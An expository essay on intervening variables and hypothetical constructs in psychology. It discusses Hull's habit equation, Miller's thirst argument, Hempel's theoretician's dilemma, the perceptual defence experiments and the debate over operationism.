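Tolman proposed intervening variables as a way to break the complicated relation between an animal's circumstances and its behaviour into manageable parts. How often rats turn left at a fork in a maze, for example, may depend on their feeding schedule, the kind of food and many other conditions. "Drive" could stand for the contribution of the feeding schedule, which an experimenter could work out once and then combine with the other parts. Tolman wrote that testing every combination of conditions would be a "humanly endless task". MacCorquodale and Meehl found this a weak reason for using intervening variables, because an experimenter still has to test some combinations to learn whether the parts combine as the theory supposes.

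Hull gave the parts mathematical form. He supposed that drive multiplies *habit strength*, the lasting effect of training. If a rat's habit strength is 40 and its drive is 0.5, its tendency to respond is 20, and with no drive even a well-trained rat does nothing. Habit strength, *S*, had its own equation:

*S* = *M* × (1 − e⁻ᵏʷ) × e⁻ʲᵗ × e⁻ᵘᵗ′ × (1 − e⁻ⁱᴺ)

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* is the delay before it arrives, *t*′ is the time between the stimulus and the response, and *N* is the number of rewarded trials. *M* is the maximum habit strength, and *k*, *j*, *u* and *i* are constants the experimenter fits to the data. The factors containing *w* and *N* start at zero and rise towards 1, so larger rewards and more trials strengthen the habit, with diminishing returns. The other two factors start at 1 and fall towards zero as the delays lengthen.

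Suppose that *M* is 100 and that in one experiment the four factors equal 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75. Habit strength is then 100 × 0.27 = 27. One theorist might multiply the factors for amount and delay to get 0.72, called "incentive", and multiply the other two to get 0.375, called "association". Another might multiply the factors for amount and number of trials to get 0.6, called "experience of food", and the two time factors to get 0.45, called "timing". Both theorists predict 27, and their predictions will match in every other experiment too. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent sets of variables, which is the number of ways to sort four factors into groups. A theorist can also drop habit strength and write the response directly as a function of the number of rewards and the hours without food.

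No experiment could show that incentive and association, rather than experience of food and timing, are the real causes of the rat's behaviour. The experimenter produced the behaviour by changing the amount of food, the two delays and the number of trials, and grouping them either way adds no further cause. As with electrical resistance, once the equation fits, there is no further question of whether the variable exists.

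Hull sometimes gave his variables a surplus meaning that his mathematics did not need. In his equations, "inhibition" is an amount subtracted from the tendency to respond, but he also described it as a substance that the bloodstream gradually removes from the muscles, a claim that a physiologist could check.

### Nine relations or six

Neal Miller, a Yale psychologist who had worked in Hull's tradition, gave a better reason for the inner step in his 1959 chapter *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts*. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or giving it a strong salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how fast the rat presses a lever for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat refuses it. Without an inner variable, the experimenter needs nine relations to describe how each treatment affects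 each measure. If all three treatments act through thirst, six are enough, three relating the treatments to thirst and three relating thirst to the measures.

In general, *m* treatments and *n* measures require *m* × *n* relations without a construct such as thirst and *m* + *n* with it. Ten of each require 100 relations without it and 20 with it. With two of each, both counts are four. With one of each, adding thirst increases the number of relations from one to two.

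Miller's six relations fit only some of the results that nine separate relations could describe, so the simplification is a claim about rats that could be false. Regrouping Hull's equation is different, because all 15 groupings fit the same results.

It also lets an experimenter predict results. Thirst has no natural unit, so the experimenter can measure it by the millilitres a rat drinks. This fixes one of the six relations by convention and leaves five to find by experiment. Three experiments measure how much rats drink after each treatment, and two more measure how fast water-deprived rats press the lever and how much quinine they tolerate. The experimenter can then predict the other four results, which are the lever pressing and quinine tolerance of rats given dry food or salt, without further experiments.

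### A test for a single variable

Let *x* be the number of hours without water and *y* the dose of salt. If thirst is a single variable *T*, then *T* = *h*(*x*) for a deprived rat and *T* = *k*(*y*) for a salted one. The amount drunk is *f*(*T*) and the rate of lever pressing is *g*(*T*), whichever treatment produced the thirst. Suppose the experimenter adjusts the dose until both rats drink the same amount:

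*f*(*h*(*x*)) = *f*(*k*(*y*))

If more thirst always means more drinking, the two amounts of thirst must be equal, so *h*(*x*) = *k*(*y*). It follows that

*g*(*h*(*x*)) = *g*(*k*(*y*))

so the rats must also press the lever at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to quinine and to any other measure of thirst. Two treatments that match on one measure must match on all of them.

The numbers in this table are invented:

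| Treatment | Water drunk | Presses per minute | Quinine that stops drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours without water | 12 ml | 20 | 0.03% |
| Salt, if the test succeeds | 12 ml | 20 | 0.03% |
| Salt, if the test fails | 12 ml | 11 | 0.03% |

In the last row, the salted rats drink as much as rats that have gone 24 hours without water. But suppose deprived rats press 11 times a minute, as the salted rats do, after only 10 hours, when they drink 7 ml. The salted rats would then be as thirsty as 24-hour rats by the measure of drinking but only as thirsty as 10-hour rats by the measure of pressing, and a single quantity cannot have both values.

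A failure could have other causes. Salt might make the rats ill, so that they press less for anything. The experimenter can check this by testing whether salted rats also press less to turn off a bright light. A measure may also reach a ceiling. If a rat's stomach holds only 12 ml, two rats may drink equal amounts although one is much thirstier, so their equal drinking gives no reason to expect equal pressing.

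One version of the test does not need an exact match. If both measures rise with thirst, a treatment that produces more drinking than another cannot produce less pressing. A result showing more drinking but less pressing is harder to explain away, because a ceiling can hide a difference between two treatments but cannot reverse it.

### Rats that ate more and worked less

Damage to a small region near the base of a rat's brain, around the ventromedial nucleus of the hypothalamus, can make the rat overeat and grow fat. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes an experiment in which rats began overeating within minutes after the anaesthetic wore off, so obesity did not cause the overeating. An obvious explanation was that the damage made them hungrier.

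Miller, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson tested this explanation in 1950 by measuring hunger in several ways. When food was freely available, the damaged rats ate more than normal rats. But they ate less when they had to lift a weighted lid to reach the food, and they pressed a bar less often when only occasional presses produced food. Less quinine was enough to put them off eating. The damaged rats were therefore hungrier than normal rats as measured by how much freely available food they ate, but less hungry by the other measures.

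No single variable that increases both eating and work can explain this reversal. The report, *Decreased "Hunger" but Increased Food Intake Resulting from Hypothalamic Lesions*, uses "hunger" for what the work and quinine measures had in common, and no longer treats free eating as a reliable sign of it. This usage had some support, because several quite different measures agreed, but it left the overeating unexplained. The damaged rats may have begun a meal less hungry than normal but lacked whatever usually ends a meal, which would require a second variable for stopping.

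Later researchers argued that rats with the brain damage were fussy about taste because they were obese, not as a direct result of the damage. If so, the quinine result shows less about what this part of the brain does. But a single hunger variable would still not explain the results, because obesity would lower one supposed sign of hunger in rats that still eat more than normal.

### How hunger and thirst affect each other

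Verplanck and Hayes, in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, found further trouble without damaging any brains. Twelve rats spent 21 hours with food and water, food alone, water alone, or neither. After another half-hour with nothing, they had an hour with food, water or both. There were 12 combinations, and every rat went through all of them in random order, with five days on each. These are the average amounts of water the rats drank in the final hour:

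| Available for the 21 hours | Water drunk when offered water only | Water drunk when offered food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 3.20 g | 4.77 g |
| Food only | 14.00 g | 15.85 g |
| Water only | 1.08 g | 7.26 g |
| Neither | 4.18 g | 10.05 g |

Hours without water did not alone determine thirst, judging by how much the rats drank. Two groups had gone 21½ hours without water, one with food and one without. When offered water alone, the rats that had had food drank 14.00 grams, and the rats that had had nothing drank 4.18 grams. Rats that had had both food and water all day drank 3.20 grams, and the small difference between this and 4.18 grams could have been due to chance.

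That near-match allows the single-variable test. When food was also in the cage, the rats that had gone without food and water drank 10.05 grams and the well-supplied rats drank 4.77. Rats that had been given water but no food drank less than the well-supplied rats when offered water alone, but more when offered food too.

Eating showed the same pattern. When offered only food, rats that had gone without water ate 1.11 grams, while well-supplied rats ate 2.52. When water was also available, the water-deprived rats ate 5.55 grams and the well-supplied rats 3.60. An experimenter who saw only one of these comparisons would call the water-deprived rats less hungry or hungrier than the others, depending on which comparison it was.

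This is partly because rats deprived of one substance take less of the other. Over the 21 hours, rats without food drank 12.94 grams of water, compared with 31.30 for rats that had both. Rats without water ate 11.13 grams of dry food, compared with 19.66. Withholding food therefore also deprives the rat of water, in effect, which Verplanck and Hayes called "self-imposed" deprivation. Brown, by contrast, lists drinking among the activities that hunger often intensifies.

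Two follow-up experiments showed that this hidden shortage can appear within an hour. In the first, rats had water but no food for 21 hours. Those that then spent an hour with neither drank about 1.3 grams in a later test, while those that spent the hour eating dry food without water drank 10.5 grams. In the second, rats had dry food but no water for 21 hours. Those that then spent an hour with neither ate 1.61 grams in the test, while those given water for that hour ate 6.02 grams. The first experiment used 48 rats in four groups, and the second used only three rats per group.

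A defender of thirst as a single variable can use the follow-ups to explain part of the main experiment's results. When food is present during the drinking test, a hungry rat eats a lot of it and becomes thirsty before the hour is over. The two columns of the table may then measure two different amounts of thirst, each consistent with the drinking recorded. This is a fair reply, so these reversals are weaker evidence against a single thirst than Miller, Bailey and Stevenson's results are against a single hunger. But to predict how much a rat will drink, the defender must now know how hungry it is and whether food is available, and cannot calculate its thirst just from its hours without water.

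### Hinde's criticism of unitary drives

Robert Hinde, a British zoologist who studied animal behaviour, disputed in *Unitary Drives* (1959) many theorists' assumption that one variable controlled all the behaviour in a group such as feeding or fighting. He argued that the behaviours in such a group often do not rise and fall together, because different factors affect them. A single drive might be a convenient first description, but it became an obstacle when researchers treated it as the explanation, since they then had little reason to look for the separate factors that start, direct and end an activity.

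Hinde also criticised theories in which drive works like energy that builds up and is discharged by behaviour. In these theories, an animal stops eating because it has used up its hunger energy. But it might stop because its stomach is full, because of the taste of the food, or because it has seen a predator, and each explanation would need its own experiment to test it.

One can respond by adding more variables, but this quickly removes Miller's saving. Suppose there are two kinds of hunger, and that each depends on all three treatments and affects all three measures. The theory then has 2 × (3 + 3) = 12 relations, three more than a theory without hunger. Two variables reduce the number of relations only if many of these relations are missing or if there are many more treatments and measures. With ten of each, two variables require 40 relations instead of 100. Psychologists who study test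 scores also have to decide how many variables to assume, and they use factor models to do so.

### Skinner's objection and the theoretician's dilemma

Skinner had a more basic objection, which would apply even if hunger and thirst passed every test. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a chain of three links: somebody deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If deprivation reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, then deprivation reliably produces drinking, and a scientist can study that relation directly without mentioning thirst. If either step is unreliable, thirst still does not help much, because an experimenter who cannot observe it separately must infer it from the deprivation or the drinking.

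If thirst is a function *h* of hours without water, *x*, and drinking is a function *f* of thirst, then drinking is *f*(*h*(*x*)), which is itself a function of *x*. An experimenter can find that function by plotting drinking against hours without water, without considering thirst. Skinner could accept that inner states exist, but he thought they were of little use for predicting and controlling behaviour. He also thought they left the important question unanswered, because anyone who explains drinking by thirst must then explain the thirst.

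Skinner also thought that inner explanations did harm. In 1974 he complained that they had "kept attention away from the external antecedent events" that might have explained the behaviour (quoted in Wilson, 2001, *Some Notes on Theoretical Constructs*). For example, a parent who says that a child refuses dinner because he "isn't hungry" may not ask whether he ate biscuits at four o'clock.

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel gave the problem its best-known general form. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, asked why scientists refer to unobserved things when their aim is to connect things that they can observe. The argument runs:

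1. The terms of a theory either succeed in connecting observable events or they do not.
2. If they do not, they are useless.
3. If they do, they lead from some observable events to others, and a law could connect those events directly, so the terms are unnecessary.
4. Theoretical terms are therefore either useless or unnecessary.

Hempel used floating to show why scientists introduce such terms. The generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball that weighs 400 grams and takes up 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.4, so it floats on water, which has a specific gravity of 1. This law has fewer exceptions and applies to every solid and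 every liquid. But anyone could state it without the term, by comparing the solid's weight with that of an equal volume of the liquid. Specific gravity is like Hull's habit strength in this respect, and premise 3 is correct about specific gravity.

Hempel rejected the conclusion because he rejected the assumption behind premise 3, that a theory's only purpose is to lead by strict logic from one set of observations to another. Scientists also use theories to make inferences that are only probable. His example was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 °C. A chemist who notices the smell, the solubility and the burns may conclude that a sample is white phosphorus and keep it cool. The theory implies only that white phosphorus has all these properties, so the chemist's observations do not logically guarantee that the sample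 will catch fire. The chemist predicts this by judging that the sample is probably white phosphorus, and a replacement theory that preserves only the strict logical consequences would not support that prediction.

Hempel later doubted the account of theories he had used here, on which a theory's special vocabulary gets its meaning from links to a separate vocabulary for observations. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes a 1969 lecture in which Hempel called the account "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable". The dilemma requires some line between the two vocabularies, though, as Hempel had pointed out, it does not depend on exactly where the line is drawn.

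### A later behaviourist version

Wilson renewed the objection with the example of expectancy, the idea that a rat runs to the end of an alley because it predicts food there. The rat cannot report this prediction, so an investigator can infer it only from the rat's history and what it does next. Wilson asks what the prediction adds to the explanation if the history and behaviour agree well. If they do not agree, the investigator has no good ground for saying that the prediction was absent, since history and behaviour were the only evidence of it.

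Wilson accepts some unobserved causes. An astronomer who sees a planet stray from its expected path may suppose that an unseen planet is pulling it. Wilson allows this because the unseen planet would be the same kind of thing as the visible one and somebody could eventually observe it. Wilson objects mainly to inner causes that nobody could observe even in principle, and to speculation about nerves by people who don't study them.

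The objection is hard to answer when an inner variable links only one kind of history to one kind of behaviour. The variable then does not reduce the number of relations to be stated, makes no new predictions, and can be replaced by a law linking the history directly to the behaviour. Skinner's chain and Wilson's example both have this form, but Miller's example has three kinds of history and three kinds of behaviour.

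### What a drive can add

Suppose a new drug makes rats drink as much as they do after 24 hours without water. Direct laws about deprivation, dry food and salt do not mention the drug, so they give no reason to expect any particular rate of lever pressing. The theory of a single thirst predicts that the drugged rats will press as fast as rats deprived of water for 24 hours, much as Hempel's chemist predicts the fire from the smell.

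A follower of Skinner could reply that this prediction does not need thirst either, because it is enough to say that any treatment that makes rats drink a certain amount also makes them press at a certain rate. That is true, but this new law includes the claim that Miller used thirst to express, that it makes no difference what caused the drinking. The objection is then only a warning not to assume that "thirst" names anything more than this pattern.

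*On the role of theory in behavior analysis* extends this reply by arguing that behaviourists' own terms are hypothetical too. A researcher who calls a pigeon's grain a "reinforcer", for instance, expects it to have effects beyond the pecks already observed. On this view, "reinforcer" is the same kind of term as those other psychologists use for inner variables, so anyone who keeps it has to judge the other terms by how well their predictions turn out.

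But successful predictions do not prove that the construct names a real thing. Wilson points out that nineteenth-century theories of the ether, an invisible substance supposed to carry light, led to much productive research, and that physicists now deny that the ether exists. *On behaviorism, theories, and hypothetical constructs* argues that psychologists who use inner variables often fail to separate the belief that a theory describes real things from the belief that it is merely a useful instrument. Miller's six relations could all be correct even if nothing in the rat's brain corresponded to thirst as a whole.

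Physiologists can investigate the bodily causes of thirst directly. When a person or a rat loses water or takes in salt, the blood becomes more concentrated, which leads to drinking. Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012), in *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water*, proposed that monkeys' willingness to work for water depends on their hydration level as well as on the size of the reward. They used the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood as an index of hydration level.

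A blood test answers the strongest part of Skinner's objection because it measures the middle link separately from the water deprivation and the drinking. Suppose nobody knows when a stray dog last drank, how hot the day was or whether it has eaten something salty. A law about hours without water then cannot predict how much the dog will drink, but a blood sample taken beforehand can help. Skinner could still ask what made the blood concentrated, but finding that earlier cause would not make the blood irrelevant.

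However, physiological evidence has not always supported the original construct. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers believed that the ventromedial region of the hypothalamus contained a fullness centre, and that the side of the hypothalamus contained a hunger centre because rats with damage there stopped eating. Later work showed that this damage also disturbed the rats' senses and movements and cut many nerve pathways, so their failure to eat was poor evidence that they had lost their hunger.

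Thirst also has more than one bodily cause. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* found that people's ratings of their thirst rose with one physiological index and fell with another, and used a statistical model to trace these effects through connections in the brain. An animal that has lost a lot of blood will drink even if its remaining blood is no more concentrated than before. An investigator who defined thirst by blood concentration alone would have to say that this animal was drinking without being thirsty.

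## Disturbing words that people are slow to report

Thirst has several known causes and several signs, so Miller could check whether they agreed. In the late 1940s psychologists proposed another internal process, *perceptual defence*, by which the mind keeps a person from perceiving a disturbing word. They inferred it mostly from one kind of response: people needed a longer look at such words before they reported them.

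Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman used the term in 1947, the same year Postman criticised Thorndike's satisfiers. Leckett (1973), in *The Effect of Pupil Size on Recognition Thresholds*, describes their work as part of a wider search for effects of motives on perception. In one experiment of the period, Bruner and Goodman asked ten children from well-to-do homes and ten from poor homes to adjust a spot of light until it looked as big as a coin. Both groups made the spot too big, and the poor children made it larger than the well-to-do children did.

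Elliott McGinnies published the best-known experiment on disturbing words, *Emotionality and Perceptual Defense*, in 1949. In such experiments, a device called a tachistoscope shows a word for a set fraction of a second. The experimenter starts with a flash too short for anyone to read the word and lengthens it until the person names the word correctly. That exposure time is the person's *recognition threshold* for the word. McGinnies tested eight men and eight women on neutral words and on seven socially taboo ones, including "whore" and "bitch". The taboo words had higher thresholds. McGinnies also recorded the galvanic skin response, an electrical change in the skin that accompanies sweating. The response was larger for taboo words even when the flash was too short for the person to name the word.

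McGinnies concluded that people learn to avoid words with unpleasant meanings. In his account, such a word arouses anxiety, which produces a measurable skin response, and the person avoids further anxiety by failing to recognise the word.

This seems to require people to read a word in order to avoid reading it. In 1951 Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary offered evidence that something like this could happen. They paired some syllables with electric shocks, and when they later flashed the syllables, people's skin responded more to those that had come with shocks, even when people failed to identify them. Lazarus and McCleary called this discrimination without awareness *subception*. The syllables were not swear words, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain why people failed to name them. But someone who catches one letter of a syllable may react to it without having seen enough to name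 it. The experiment also gives no evidence that anything stopped people from naming the syllables.

### Other reasons for a late report

Perceptual defence avoids the simplest form of circularity, because an experimenter can decide which words are taboo before flashing any of them and predict that those words will have higher thresholds. The construct is therefore linked to both a property of the word and the person's report, but other processes would also fit those two links.

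Davis Howes and Richard Solomon proposed two of them in 1950. One was that McGinnies's participants may have read the taboo words as early as the neutral ones but been reluctant to say them to an experimenter because they were embarrassed. A student who thought the word was "whore" had more reason to wait for another flash than one who thought it was "river", because a wrong guess would be more awkward. Embarrassment could also make the student sweat, which would explain the skin responses.

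Walters, Banks and Ryder (1959), in *A test of the perceptual defense hypothesis*, also found higher thresholds for taboo words and argued that social learning could readily explain them. People learn that a word acceptable to some listeners brings disapproval from others, so a student may hesitate to say it in front of an instructor. If that is the whole explanation, the threshold should fall when the listener is a friend.

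Howes and Solomon also proposed that people were slow to recognise the taboo words because the words were rare. People need longer exposures to recognise rare words than common ones, and McGinnies's taboo words seldom appeared in print. The exposure needed falls roughly with the logarithm of a word's frequency, so an increase from 1 to 10 appearances per million shortens it about as much as an increase from 10 to 100. If rarity is the explanation, a rare word with no emotional meaning should also have a high threshold.

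Rarity could make a word harder to see, or it could make people less likely to guess it. Goldiamond and Hawkins (1958), in *Vexierversuch*, obtained the logarithmic relationship without showing any words, so guessing is enough to produce it. An experimenter could flash blanks and score each guess against a prepared list. If people guessed a certain common word on one flash in 10 and a certain rare word on one in 50, they would take an average of 10 flashes to "recognise" the common word and 50 to "recognise" the rare one. If each flash were longer than the last, the rare word would appear to have a higher threshold.

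This does not prove that guessing explains the whole effect when real words are on the screen. Counts of printed words are also a poor measure of how familiar a swear word is, since people hear many words that publishers avoid. Sandwith and Evans (1977), in *'Taboo word' norms*, compiled norms among college students and found no correlation between word frequency and perceptual defence. This is only weak evidence against Howes and Solomon, because a pilot study with 30 students could have missed a modest relationship.

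### Separating the word shown from the word spoken

In *Operationism and the Concept of Perception*, Garner, Hake and Eriksen (1956) proposed a general way to deal with such rivals. They called it *converging operations*, a set of experiments chosen so that together they rule out rival accounts of a response. Researchers therefore have to list the rivals first, then find an experiment in which the rivals predict different results.

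A little algebra shows why McGinnies's experiment could not do this. Let *b* be the threshold for a neutral word, *p* the extra exposure that people need when the word shown is taboo, and *r* the extra exposure before they respond when the word they must speak is taboo. McGinnies's participants spoke the word they saw, so the difference between taboo and neutral words was

(*b* + *p* + *r*) − *b* = *p* + *r*

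Someone who believes in perceptual defence takes this difference to be all *p*, and someone who believes in reluctance takes it to be all *r*.

Repeating the experiment does not separate *p* from *r*. Suppose the true difference is 40 milliseconds and individuals typically vary around it by 20. With 16 people, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is 20/√16, or 5 milliseconds. With 1,600 people it is half a millisecond. The experimenter knows very precisely that *p* + *r* is about 40, but *p* may still be 40 and *r* zero, or the other way round. The skin response, though measured with a different instrument, doesn't separate them either, because both anxiety and embarrassment would raise it.

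In a design of the kind Garner, Hake and Eriksen had in mind, the experimenter breaks the tie between seeing and saying. People learn to say "river" when they see a certain taboo word, and to say the taboo word when they see "river". Together with ordinary trials, this gives four thresholds:

| | Neutral word spoken | Taboo word spoken |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral word shown** | *b* | *b* + *r* |
| **Taboo word shown** | *b* + *p* | *b* + *p* + *r* |

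Comparing the two rows now gives *p*, and comparing the two columns gives *r*. With an invented *b* of 50 milliseconds and a total difference of 40, the predictions are:

| Word shown | Word spoken | If only seeing matters | If only saying matters | If each contributes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Taboo | Neutral | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Neutral | Taboo | 50 | 90 | 70 |
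| Taboo | Taboo | 90 | 90 | 90 |

McGinnies had data only for the top and bottom rows of this second table, where all three accounts predict the same numbers. Their predictions differ in the middle rows.

The algebra assumes that the two effects add. They might not if, for instance, saying a taboo word is especially awkward when it has just been on the screen. The experimenter would notice this, because *r* would be larger when a taboo word was shown than when a neutral one was.

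Even a clear effect of the word shown could have explanations other than poorer perception. If the taboo words are rarer than the neutral ones, rarity could produce the effect, so another experiment would have to use neutral words that are just as rare. Reluctance could also produce it, because a person who says "river" on seeing "whore" avoids saying the word but still tells the experimenter what they read. Ruling out reluctance might require written, anonymous answers. Each of these experiments alone is inconclusive, but any single alternative to poorer perception would have to explain the results of all of them.

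### What the later experiments found

Robert Zajonc ran the crossed design in 1962. People said a neutral word when they recognised a taboo one, and vice versa. Leckett reports that the results did not support perceptual defence. A supporter of the idea could object that people in such a design have to become familiar with the words in advance, so a disturbing word may disturb them less by the time the flashes begin.

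Other experimenters kept the ordinary pairing and tried to measure people's tendency to give certain responses, so that they could subtract it. Mathews and Wertheimer (1958) mixed blank flashes with real ones. To take invented figures, suppose a person says a neutral word on 50% of the flashes that show it and 20% of the blanks, and a taboo word on 30% of the flashes that show it and 10% of the blanks. After subtraction, the neutral word scores 30 and the taboo word 20, so the person still recognises the taboo word less well. Scores in the real experiment favoured perceptual defence.

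Michael Goldstein found an apparent defence effect in a group who were shown no words. They saw only typewritten hash marks but believed that these were words too faint or brief to read. They chose their answers from a list of four neutral and four anxiety-arousing words. If such a group picks neutral words 60% of the time, each neutral word gets an average of 15% of the choices and each disturbing word 10%. An experimenter who scored these choices against a list of words supposedly shown would find better recognition of neutral words. Leckett objects that people in this group may have believed they perceived a word, so that perception of a kind took place. Even if it did, their choices cannot show that disturbing words were harder to see, because none were shown.

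In another study, Goldstein, Himmelfarb and Feder showed people an emotional word and a neutral word side by side and asked where a named word was. People answered with a position, which nobody would be embarrassed to give. But they tended to place emotional words on the left and neutral words on the right, so these answers also had a response bias.

*Evidence for Perceptual Defense Uncontaminated by Response Bias* (Bootzin and Natsoulas, 1965) provided the strongest evidence for perceptual defence. After each flash, people chose which of two words they had seen, and the two were either both neutral or both anxiety-arousing. Reluctance to choose disturbing words could not lower the score, because there was no neutral word to choose instead. A preference for one word of a pair would raise the score when that word was correct and lower it when it was wrong. With flashes of 0.03 seconds, people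 were still less accurate on the anxiety-arousing words. The difference shrank as they saw the words repeatedly, until it was no longer statistically significant. That decline makes the defender's objection to Zajonc's experiment more plausible.

But these results had another possible explanation. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, reviewed recent experiments and defined perceptual defence as a relative failure of perception itself, caused by the emotional character of the stimulus. Following the psychologist Gerald Blum, he also described a rival, the *stimulus-effect hypothesis*, in which the word arouses a conflict that disrupts the person's response. In that case, the person may have seen the disturbing word as well as any other but chosen badly because they were upset.

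Neither blank flashes nor matched choices rule this out. A blank arouses no conflict, so it cannot show how much conflict interferes with an answer. Matched choices remove a preference for neutral answers, but an upset person may choose badly between any two words. Natsoulas concluded that every experiment he discussed needed further converging operations to rule out the stimulus-effect hypothesis. An experimenter could follow each flash with an unrelated choice, such as whether a tone is high or low. If disturbing words made people worse at judging the tone, that would suggest the words disrupt responding in general.

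Seeing and saying may also not be separate steps. Leckett describes an argument by Norman Dixon, who wrote a 1971 book on subliminal perception, that people can pick up part of a word shown in a tachistoscope. Someone who sees the first letter and rough length guesses the rest, and is likely to choose a common or acceptable word. What they saw limits the possible guesses, and their guessing habits determine which one they report. Dixon also pointed out that the same word supposedly affects perception, is what the person is trying to perceive, and is what the person uses to report it. Leckett concluded that the phenomenon still had no full explanation.

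Researchers continued to use converging operations to study perception in people who cannot describe what they perceive. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, applied them to infants' sensitivity to how living bodies move. They describe repeatedly testing competing interpretations until only one plausible interpretation remains. They add that knowing how a perceptual ability develops, and how it works in adults, narrows the choice but cannot single out one interpretation. The requirement that only one plausible interpretation remain matters here, because an experiment designed only to exclude reluctance would not have ruled out the stimulus-effect hypothesis.

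### Whether measurements define concepts

Garner, Hake and Eriksen's title refers to *operationism*, the doctrine that the procedures for measuring a concept define it. It came from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and that all the existing gauges failed at them.

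Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light that travels there and back. Bridgman held that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts of length, because the operations differ. If both methods give the same number wherever both can be used, he considered that only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

Psychologists took up Bridgman's doctrine in the 1930s but changed it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, argues that Bridgman wanted to replace unobservable concepts with operations, whereas Tolman used operations to make such concepts respectable. Tolman proposed to define a rat's demand for food as the number of times it would cross an electrified grid to eat after a set time without food. Green objects that this number depends on the rat's tolerance of shock as well as its need for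 food. It has the same defect as McGinnies's thresholds, which also reflect two influences.

"Perceptual defence" had both kinds of definition. In 1961 W. P. Brown (not the Brown who wrote *The Motivation of Behavior*) used it as a descriptive term for any systematic relationship between how emotional a stimulus is and how easily people recognise it. McGinnies certainly found perceptual defence in this sense, whether the cause was fear, embarrassment or rarity, but the thresholds he measured don't settle whether it occurred in Natsoulas's sense. A writer who shifts from Brown's meaning to Natsoulas's turns a label into an explanation, as MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that writers did with "libido".

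Randolph Grace (2001), in *On the Failure of Operationism*, argued that converging operations rescue Bridgman's approach. Grace thought psychologists went wrong in the 1930s by supposing that a single set of operations could define an unobserved construct. Grace read Bridgman as requiring evidence from at least two independent sets of operations, and called converging operationism "the only potentially valid method of making inferences regarding unobservable constructs".

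Green, in *Operationism again*, replied that using converging operations means abandoning the doctrine. If a concept is nothing but the operation that measures it, two operations give two concepts, and there is "nothing for the operations to converge upon". The philosopher L. J. Russell had similarly objected in 1928 that length measured with one ruler would be a different concept from length measured with another, or even with the same ruler on another day. The operations might still agree, but Green compares this to a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly both reading 37.

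A strict operationist can partly answer the comparison. The thermometer and the tape agree once, by luck, and a fever would make their readings differ, whereas a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation agree for thousands of objects. The operationist can record this wider agreement as a law connecting two concepts, without supposing that both methods measure a single length. But this answer does not help Garner, Hake and Eriksen, who proposed the crossed experiment to find out whether the thresholds in the ordinary experiment reflected poorer perception. If the two experiments defined different concepts, the crossed experiment could not correct a mistaken interpretation of the ordinary one.

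Grace could fall back on Bridgman's later, weaker view that operations are necessary but not sufficient for a concept's scientific meaning. Perceptual defence can then mean more than any one measurement of it, and several experiments can test the same claim. Green agrees that experimenters should measure unobserved variables in several ways, but he argues that this practice is inconsistent with any version of the doctrine strict enough to achieve Bridgman's original aim of giving science concepts that no later discovery could overturn.

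In *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, Bickhard objects that Grace confuses what a concept means with how researchers measure and test it. For example, a psychologist may suppose that one of two tasks requires an extra mental step, and predict that people will be slower at it and make more errors. Response times and error counts test the prediction, but "an extra step" does not mean slower responses, more errors, or both.

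Green and Bickhard are right about the strict doctrine, since an experiment can correct a claim only if the claim's meaning does not depend on that experiment. Grace's requirement of two independent operations still holds as a rule about evidence, but it is too weak as stated. McGinnies met it in 1949 by using a tachistoscope and recording skin responses, yet embarrassment could explain both results. Three years after Garner, Hake and Eriksen's paper, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter check for psychological tests, which compares measures of different traits as well as different measures of the same trait.

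## Anxiety and intelligence inferred from test scores

Campbell and Fiske designed their check for constructs on which people differ, such as anxiety and intelligence. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, but cannot make a calm student permanently anxious. Psychologists therefore usually infer such constructs from test scores and look for correlations across many people.

The Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale is a list of 50 statements about worry, tension, poor sleep and the like, which people mark as true or false of themselves. Janet Taylor built it in the early 1950s from an existing personality inventory, using statements that clinicians judged to describe outward signs of anxiety. If a student gives the anxious answer to 35 of the statements, a psychologist who explains those answers by the student's anxiety is arguing in a circle, because the answers are the only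 evidence of the anxiety. But Taylor used the score to predict how readily a person learns to blink at a signal, which the statements don't mention.

### A questionnaire and a blink

In eyeblink conditioning, a person repeatedly receives a signal, such as a tone, followed by a puff of air at the eye. The puff makes anyone blink. After enough pairings, many people begin to blink at the signal, before the puff arrives.

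Taylor's prediction came from Hull's theory, in which drive multiplies habit strength. Spence assumed that anxiety is one source of drive (Zinbarg and Revelle, 1989, *Personality and Conditioning*). Of two students who have learned equally well, the more anxious one should therefore blink more often. In 1951 Taylor compared students with very high and very low anxiety scores, and the high scorers gave more conditioned blinks. Spence and others found the same in later experiments.

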